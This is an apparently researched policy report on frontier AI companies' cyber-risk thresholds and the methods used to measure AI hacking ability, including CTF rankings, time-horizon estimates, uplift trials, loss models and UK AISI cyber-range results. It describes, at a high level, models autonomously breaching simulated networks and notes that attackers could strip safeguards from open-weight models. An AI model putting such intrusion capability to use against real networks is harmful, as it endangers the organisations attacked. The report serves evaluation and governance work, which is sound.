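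The evidence came from 50 capture-the-flag challenges supplied by Irregular, the laboratory that also tested Astra. Beam worked alone and could run up to 1,000 commands per challenge, with no credit for partial solutions. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, and it had the second-highest score on the 14 hard ones. It failed the single expert challenge, which only one model solved. The two best models solved 31 of the 50, and the others solved between 6 and 30.

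Beam did better than every Western open-weight model in the comparison but worse than the leading open-weight models. Because the comparison included those stronger models, Reflection could describe Beam as consistent with what was already available. If the comparison had included only Western models, Beam would have been the strongest, and Reflection would have had to argue that Beam's lead was not material.

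Reflection also based the rating on the benefit of an open release to defenders and on Beam's ability, which it judged "competent but clearly bounded", good enough for standard exploits but not for completing a difficult intrusion from start to finish. So Beam might well have passed an absolute test. The definition would matter more for a stronger model. If a competitor had already released an open-weight model that could complete whole intrusions, Reflection could release an equally capable one and still rate it Limited.

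The scores warrant caution for two reasons. First, Beam missed five of the easy challenges, which is odd because it did so well on the hard ones and most models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. Second, Beam issues commands through software called a harness, which Reflection had not tuned for hacking. Reflection concedes that a stronger harness could raise the scores materially. Attackers can build one themselves, and Reflection cannot withdraw the model if they do.

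The hacking test also compared models only with other models, without human attackers. This makes it cheaper and easier to repeat, but it does not measure how much a person would gain from Beam. For biological weapons, Reflection did run a small trial with people, giving ten novices Beam and ten others the rival open-weight model Kimi K3. That trial measured uplift over a competitor, so it could not show whether both groups had gained a great deal over internet search.

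### No number for "material"

None of the four developers gives a value for the margin d. Jackson and colleagues criticise this omission, and a wider review found the same problem across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the reviewers criticise thresholds that use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

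The review dates from December 2025, before Google's and Anthropic's current versions, so its scores don't directly apply to them. But Google still uses both of those words. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique of the April 2026 version, describes that version as an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

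Because these thresholds are vague, an outsider can't predict what a company will do when a model gets close to one, or check afterwards whether the company kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Amazon alone decides what counts as a "material" uplift, so it would be difficult to show that it had ignored one.

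Their remedy pairs a measure of how much risk the model poses with a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the first reaches a set value, the second must reach its own set value. A cyber version might require safeguards to stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests if moderately skilled testers complete five more steps of a cyber range with the model than without it. Both figures are invented. A weakness of the remedy is that without evidence linking five extra steps to real losses, the threshold would be easy to check but might not mark a dangerous level.

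### Google's early warning

Google could use a number for its "alert threshold", which is set below the cyber threshold to warn that a model might reach the cyber threshold before the next full assessment. For example, if Google judged that completing 12 steps of a cyber range roughly matched its cyber threshold, and expected models to gain up to 3 steps between assessments, it could set the alert at 9. If a model then completed 10, Google would examine how close it was to the cyber threshold and draw up a response, which in most cases would centre on safeguards.

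If Google decides that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold, it may move the alert. This can be sensible, because a test may turn out to be easier than the attacks it represents, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by resetting the alert. The alert need not be a score, because Google may base it on expert opinion and other information.

A model below the threshold counts as an acceptable risk for release, without a safety case. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for biological weapons and for models acting against human control. These levels trigger a lighter version of the process, but hacking has no such level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards as part of ordinary development, before models reach any threshold.

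### The case for judgement

The companies' argument for leaving the size of uplift open is that cyber thresholds are difficult to set and evaluate, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The paper advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios, covering the attacker, flaw, techniques, stages and likely damage, and then to look for the bottlenecks where AI help would matter most.

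A model that doubles the speed of writing fraudulent emails adds little for a gang that already sends plenty of them but can't move through a network once it is inside. A much smaller improvement in the gang's ability to move through networks could turn its failed attacks into successful ones. A single uplift threshold, d, applied to every task would ignore this difference.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI had to retire its own capture-the-flag set when models saturated it. If a company's policy had relied on a pass mark on that set, its threshold would have become useless. Meta therefore keeps no fixed list of evaluations, and Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

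Still, judgement tends to get harder as models approach the threshold, which is when the company most needs it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling out this threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). That threshold was not about hacking, but the same problem is likely wherever a company has to show that a strong model falls just short of a verbal description. The Frontier Model Forum similarly concedes that in biology, the term "significant" uplift leaves the decision to the developer.

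A company could still publish a number along with its judgement. It could state how much uplift it considers material in one scenario, explain why, and publicly revise that figure when the test is no longer informative.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Unlike its competitors, Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. It deferred one in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, did not add one, and neither did version 3.4, in force since 8 July. The current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

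Anthropic measures hacking uplift elsewhere. It grades jailbreaks on a severity scale that starts at CJS-0, based on how much they add to what an attacker can already do. SecurityBrief UK reports Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that identified the flaw before its public disclosure would have given an attacker very large uplift, but identifying it today would give none, because ordinary scanners and existing models can find it.

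This rolling baseline seems right for jailbreaks, since the purpose is to decide which ones to fix first. For its most serious biological threshold, Anthropic instead compares a model with a world that has "only... the best AI models as of 2023". This baseline falls between Google's and Reflection's because it includes AI, but only up to a fixed date. A cyber threshold could use it too, and testers could reconstruct it more easily than a world with no generative AI, provided the old models are still running.

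The rewrite also changed Anthropic's general commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. The aim was to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

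### Should only added risk count?

Anthropic's reason for the change is the main argument for counting only added risk. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Google makes the related point that some safeguards achieve much less for society unless every relevant company adopts them. The argument is hard to fault when attackers can already download an equally good model, because withholding another one protects hardly anybody and deprives defenders of its help.

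However, the argument holds only if the rival's model is as useful in practice, about as cheap, and available to the same attackers. A similar test score is not enough. A hosted model that its developer monitors closely is not equivalent to a free download, and Google's version does take the rival's safeguards into account.

Relative thresholds can also fail to count risk that companies create together. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either one would raise the number of serious attacks from 10 a year to 30. Once one model is out, releasing the other adds no attacks. If each company treats the other's release as inevitable, each can report an added risk of zero, even though together they are responsible for 20 more attacks a year. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

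Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what others have already released. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by how little risk its model adds, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision along with the chief executive. But since the policy has no cyber threshold, Anthropic would have to decide case by case whether a model's hacking ability triggers these rules.

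## Measuring AI against skilled hackers and existing tools

None of the four developers has set a numerical limit on the uplift it would tolerate. Researchers have tried to measure how AI compares with human hackers and how much it helps them. Some have entered models in hacking competitions. Others have timed experts on tasks and then given the same tasks to models, run trials in which only half the participants had AI, or asked specialists to estimate how much AI adds to the cost of cyberattacks. The results differ a lot, partly because the studies compare AI with very different people.

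### Competitions against human teams

Public CTF competitions are a cheap source of human scores, because hundreds of teams enter anyway. The organisers also write new puzzles for each event, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three of these events. They pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT or gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT sometimes got a solution wrong, but corrected it when shown the error message.

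| Event | GPT-5's rank | Active teams | Teams it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 | 92% |

GPT-5 finished 25th at ASIS, one of the hardest events of the year, just behind the team then ranked third in the world and just ahead of the team ranked seventh. It beat 93% of the active teams, a figure that excludes teams that solved nothing, and about 97% of all 715 registered teams. GPT-5 would therefore have crossed a threshold set at the level of a typical competing team, but not one set at the level of the winners. The world's third-ranked team came 24th, which suggests that one event is a noisy measure of human skill too.

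Speed comparisons need similar care. On one cryptography puzzle, which about 9% of active teams solved, GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes, the fastest team took 25 minutes, and the median successful team took almost six hours. But the human teams' times were measured from when the organisers published the puzzle, so they include any time the teams spent asleep or on other puzzles.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, made a more deliberate comparison in November 2025 with its NeuroGrid contest, which gave teams 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents, so the latter were teams of humans and AI. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the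 human-only teams.

The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams across the whole field, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the best AI teams also worked three to four times faster. However, the team that finished all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32. In this contest, AI was therefore well ahead of a typical team but slightly behind the best one. Part of the AI teams' advantage may come from skilled teams being quicker to adopt agents.

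The length of a contest also affects how an AI system ranks. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS event before it fell to 25th. At the July 2026 final of Codegate, a large South Korean competition, an AI system from the university KAIST was seventh on the first day (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*) but finished 18th (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). Twenty teams had qualified for that final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). Both AI systems seem to have solved what they could early on, while human teams kept solving challenges. A tester who stopped after a few hours would have reached a more alarming conclusion about the same systems.

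유 adds that skill at combining several AI models helped decide who won at Codegate. So the KAIST system, which worked by itself, lost to people who also had AI.

Contests usually compare a model's score, S(model) in the earlier notation, with a human team's score. This comparison shows whether AI could replace the team, but not how much AI would add to the team's score, which an uplift-based threshold requires. NeuroGrid comes closer because people worked with the agents, but the two groups consisted of different people.

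### Rating a model by task length

A model's rank in a contest depends on the other entrants. Testers can avoid this by rating the model on the length of the tasks it can complete. They time experts on tasks that range from minutes to hours, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate. This length, called the model's time horizon, is the time an expert would need, and the model may be much faster.

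Testers can estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. A common choice is

**P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes an expert time t, h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly it gets worse on longer tasks. Setting P to 80% gives a horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). If h is three hours and b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is only 45 minutes. A threshold of "one-hour tasks" would fire for this model at a 50% success rate but not at 80%.

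The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons at an 80% success rate, with 2.5 million tokens allowed per task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

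Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks would take almost two years. Mythos Preview arrived much sooner than that and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

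Other estimates are similar. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reports a doubling time of about 5 months, based on work in June 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models it tested had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with two million tokens. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, based on data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

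The agreement makes the general pace more credible, but these methods share some weaknesses. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Peters concedes that the human times in the June study relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates. Other experts may also be faster or slower than those AISI timed, and AISI has only a few human results for its six longest tasks.

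Timing experts on long tasks is expensive. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment page for a Stanford study, offers cybersecurity experts $2,000 for about ten hours, or about $200 an hour. At that rate, one expert would cost at least $9,600 for all six of AISI's longest tasks, and five experts would cost $48,000. Long tasks also become more necessary as models improve. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its suite can barely measure the strongest models. Without the token limit, their success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Even so, AISI says success on these tasks does not show how a model would do against a defended, real-world system.

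Still, a time horizon is a convenient way to turn human skill into an absolute threshold. For example, a model could count as crossing the red line if it completes 80% of tasks that take experts eight hours, within 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators would not have to hire experts again for each new model, because the experts' times are already recorded.

### Trials with and without the model

Uplift studies are the most direct way to estimate the values in the relative formula. If testers randomly choose who gets the model, the groups should differ only by chance before the exercise starts.

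Randomised trials of hacking are still rare. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran one at the research institute RAND for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 157 people, from novices to technically skilled people who were not expert hackers. Half could use leading chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants worked through three attack chains, each made up of the steps in a whole intrusion.

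On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. But the uplift in chain completion was generally not statistically significant, nor were the gains in speed, so both could be due to chance.

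The trial's size helps explain this. With 157 people in two equal groups and a completion rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points. The margin for novices is wider still because they were only part of the sample. A real gain of 10 points could easily go undetected, so a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the uplift was zero.

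The number of people that a trial needs in each group is approximately

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²**

where p is the usual completion rate and d is the smallest uplift that the trial must be able to detect. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If p is 50% and d is 10 points, n is about 390, so the trial needs roughly 780 people. If they were all experts working for eight hours at the Stanford rate, their fees alone would come to about $1.25 million. Novices cost less, but halving d always quadruples the number of people. This gives regulators a practical reason to choose a fairly large margin, since a small one may be too expensive to measure.

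The models' refusals also affected the outcome. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured uplift from chatbots with their safeguards on, which is the right comparison for judging a product. But an attacker could get more uplift from an equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

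The results quickly went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

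The two studies can't simply be combined into an uplift figure, because one measured people with chatbots and the other measured an agent working almost alone. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. But if novices with Claude Code could match the researchers' results, their uplift on the harder chains would be close to the maximum, since novices almost never completed them before. RAND published the original trial in May 2026, but its follow-up describes abilities that were publicly available in April, so a company that relied on the trial to show that uplift was low would already have been wrong when the trial came out.

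Faster and more standardised trials might help. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had experience running uplift studies. They describe solutions such as shared libraries of tasks and records of which version of a test each study used. A shared library would save researchers the work of writing new tasks, but they would still have to find people who had not seen the shared ones.

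In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants who worked with AI at a university CTF, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Comparing the two can show whether people still add something to an agent, but measuring how much the AI adds to the people would require some of them to work without it.

### Estimating the extra losses

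A higher completion rate in a trial does not reveal how much more damage attackers would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate this for nine attack scenarios, including ransomware from a criminal group and the disruption of infrastructure by a state. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They then calculated the expected loss per year as

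**L = N × A × P × D**

where N is the number of attackers, A is how many attacks each one attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. For the baseline, the researchers estimated these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on threat reports, past cases and a review by experts. They then estimated how each value would change if the attackers had a model with a certain score on two public tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.

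Because the formula multiplies its four terms, moderate increases in each one produce a large increase in the total. If AI raised every term by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Errors multiply too, so an analyst who overestimated every term by 50% would overstate the loss by the same factor. The researchers therefore asked for a range of values for each term, then drew from those ranges at random thousands of times to get a range for the total.

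In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected loss above the baseline. Losses were significantly higher still for a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in the two tests. No single term accounted for most of the increase. The results also showed no consistent difference in how much AI helps weak and strong attackers, whereas the RAND trial tentatively suggested a larger benefit for novices.

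Most of the underlying numbers came from language models. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The language models' probability estimates closely matched those of the human experts, but their estimates of increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much smaller, so the results for those eight scenarios may be lower than human experts would have given. The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and about how much a model would help attackers if it could solve harder tasks.

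Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, and it limits what the study can contribute to a red line for now. A law could in principle forbid a model that adds more than a certain amount to expected losses, and Google's threshold already refers to added expected harm. But a company and its regulator could both apply the formula correctly and get totals that differ severalfold. The formula is more immediately useful for finding where they disagree. If both accept the same values for N, A and D, for example, they can concentrate on testing P.

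### Which skilled team?

Each of these methods needs people for comparison, and "a skilled team" is a poor description of them. The definition of a *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent*, or HACCA, which dates from 2026, is more specific. A HACCA is an AI system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It must at least match level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of hacking operations:

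| Level | Type of operation | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attack | 1 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate | Up to 10 | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | Up to 100 | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top priority of the most capable states | Up to 1,000 | $1 billion |

At OC3, the human reference is ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. Ten people working full time for three months would put in about 4,800 hours, which would cost $960,000 at the Stanford rate and leave little of the budget for equipment. Six months of work would cost twice as much. Criminals may work for less or for a share of the profits, but the calculation shows that "several months" and "up to $1 million" allow for teams of very different strength.

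The comparison with human hackers makes this definition easier to picture but doesn't provide a score. Testing whether a model meets the definition would also be difficult. Someone would have to hire the ten hackers for months, build a well-defended network for them to attack, and give the model the same target. In practice, experts would probably have to judge from shorter tests whether the model was equivalent, as OpenAI did for its Critical level.

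AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about the future of AI, uses a definition that is closer to a test. It gives an AI system a rating of T if the system can solve half of the tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T. The AI may submit up to ten answers, but it may not cost more than the people. If the five experts need ten hours and earn $200 an hour each, the AI can spend up to $10,000. The definition sets the team's size and the AI's budget but leaves "top professional" undefined.

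The studies themselves have made quite different choices:

| Choice | One example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Novices in the RAND trial | The NeuroGrid team that solved all 36 challenges |
| Number of people | Five in AI 2027's definition | Ten at OC3 |
| Time | Eight hours in the RAND trial | Several months at OC3 |
| Pay | $10 each in the study by Tang and colleagues | $2,000 each in Trinity's study |
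| AI tools | None for NeuroGrid's human-only teams | Several models at Codegate |

Pay affects effort as well as recruitment. A professional may not work hard for ten hours for $10, so a test with poorly paid participants could make a model look stronger by comparison. Prize money or a bonus for each solved task would probably better show what people can do when they are motivated to succeed, as a criminal would be.

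The size of a human team has no obvious equivalent for AI. In a 2026 student cyberdefence contest, Anthropic entered as many as 32 agents against ten teams of eight students each. Its agents came seventh out of the 11 teams, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Eight agents might have done worse and 300 better, but neither number is the fair equivalent of eight students. Giving both sides the same budget is more sensible, but as computing gets cheaper, the AI can do more work for the same money, so an old model could cross the threshold without having changed.

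Whether the team may use AI probably matters most. A ban makes the comparison clean, but fewer strong teams now work without AI. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies had an AI agent. According to Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, the median time from the start of the contest to a solution fell from 26.1 hours in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. Hack The Box can't say how much of this drop came from AI, because the challenges and participants also changed. But if experts with AI now need half as long for the same work, an eight-hour task becomes a four-hour task, and the time horizon of a model that could just complete it would halve even though the model hadn't changed.

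Letting the human team use AI can also make a threshold meaningless. Suppose a law forbids any model that outperforms a skilled team, and the team may use every model on the market. Once a model is on sale, the team can run it and submit its answers. The team should then score at least as high as the model, unless its members make the results worse, so the model will almost never exceed the threshold. If the team could use only older models, the threshold would measure how much better the new model is than the previous ones.

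### How a human team becomes a fixed bar

A regulator could avoid this by setting the baseline as the team and its tools on a certain date. Freezing any baseline makes the threshold absolute, even if its legal definition is still a margin over skilled humans.

Suppose the regulator chooses ten professionals, pays them well, and gives them 40 hours to work on 36 challenges without any AI tools. The team solves 24. If the law keeps this result as its reference and sets the margin at 3, any model that solves at least 27 challenges crosses the threshold. Basing the number on the team's result may make it easier to defend.

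The number is valid only for those 36 challenges. If the answers leak, or if every new model solves all of them, the regulator will need a new set and a new human score. By then the original ten people will have changed jobs, learned new techniques and got used to working with AI. The regulator could prepare by having the same team attempt a second, harder set at the outset and keeping that set secret. That would roughly double the cost, and it would help only until models solved the harder set too.

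## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to add harder hacking tests several times as models improved. In 2023, testers mostly asked models questions about hacking and graded the answers. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a staff member explains that AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release. It therefore moved early to automated capture-the-flag (CTF) tests.

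AISI then built its cyber ranges to test whether a model could sustain a longer attack. A model that fails one CTF puzzle can go on to the next, but a model that can't find a password on a range may never reach the rest of the network.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, and the designers deliberately left a route to it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's results, describes the setup. The model works in an isolated environment with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. It scans the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords, moves between computers and takes programs apart to see how they work. When the record of its work gets too long, software condenses it so the model can continue.

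The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Testers can count steps, count milestones or record only whether the model finished, and these scores can give different impressions. In its best run in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. But AISI estimated that an expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps, or 43% of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The step count therefore overstated how close the model was to the database.

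The human times are also uncertain. By April 2026, AISI had raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Any statement that a model can do "20 hours of expert work" is therefore only approximate.

### The effect of the token budget

AISI found that scores on its ranges rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off by 100 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. A line through its two results gives

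**S(T) ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(T / 10 million)**

where T is the token budget and S is the average number of steps. Each doubling of the budget adds almost two steps. A tenfold increase adds 6.2, about three quarters of what 18 months of new models added at a fixed budget.

If a law set its limit at an average of 12 steps without specifying a token budget, Opus 4.6 would stay under the limit with 10 million tokens but reach it with about 23 million.

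More tokens can't fully make up for a weaker model, though. On this formula, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates so far from two data points, but its size suggests why the first complete run came from a better model.

The token budget also limits which models an evaluator can compare. AISI never gave GPT-4o more than 10 million tokens, so the full history of results exists only at that budget. For several later models, it made 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million, so the averages at the larger budget are less certain.

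### The first complete runs

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, but Mythos Preview could sometimes get through the difficult final part of the attack.

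Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement from 3 to 6 may well be real, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. gentic.news reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while Yellow reports 3 of 10, citing a later AISI update. Only the second figure would satisfy a rule that required success in 30% of attempts.

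The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 1.4 of the simulation's seven steps. In April, the earlier Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-network sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. When a model has to complete the steps in order, a low score may not measure its ability at the later ones.

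### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the IT network of a fictional company producing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). SpecterOps had also designed and built the ranges for AISI's earlier research, according to the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

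Zero Energy's lack of a planted route makes the test more realistic but complicates the scoring. The designers of The Last Ones knew it was solvable and what the steps were. At least until the first model found a way into Zero Energy, a failure there could in principle have meant that no way in existed. It is also harder to give partial credit for progress along a route nobody planned.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

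| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour of work, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. At the $200 an hour that the Stanford study offered its experts, $168 would pay for about 50 minutes of human work.

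Some news coverage compared the five-hour solution with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one, and that it does not show how long human attackers would need.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network, but not that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

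Both versions of Astra also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical designation, partly because the models devised a new attack from start to finish when given only a general goal.

### What the result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. This is the right setup for measuring capability, since an attacker who stole the model could also remove its safeguards. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests, and the tests could not measure how well those work.

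The network had automated security controls but no security team to detect the models, block them or reset the passwords they had stolen. Thesis9 notes that the result leaves open whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI treats the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which an attacker already has a foothold. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages and places getting into the network near the beginning. The error removed at least part of that stage. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

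In April, AISI limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to networks the attacker had already entered. Zero Energy's results come with a similar condition, so neither of the two office-network ranges shows that a model can complete an intrusion from the outside.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could make the task harder, because an attacker has nobody to trick with a fraudulent email and fewer systems to exploit, or easier, because there is less to search through after getting in. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up newly published flaws or download tools.

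### How AISI and the NCSC interpret it

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and suspects that both versions of Astra can do more than the range showed. It sees no evidence that progress in hacking ability will slow. It had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a solution had not been expected until next year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

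The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", but warns against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

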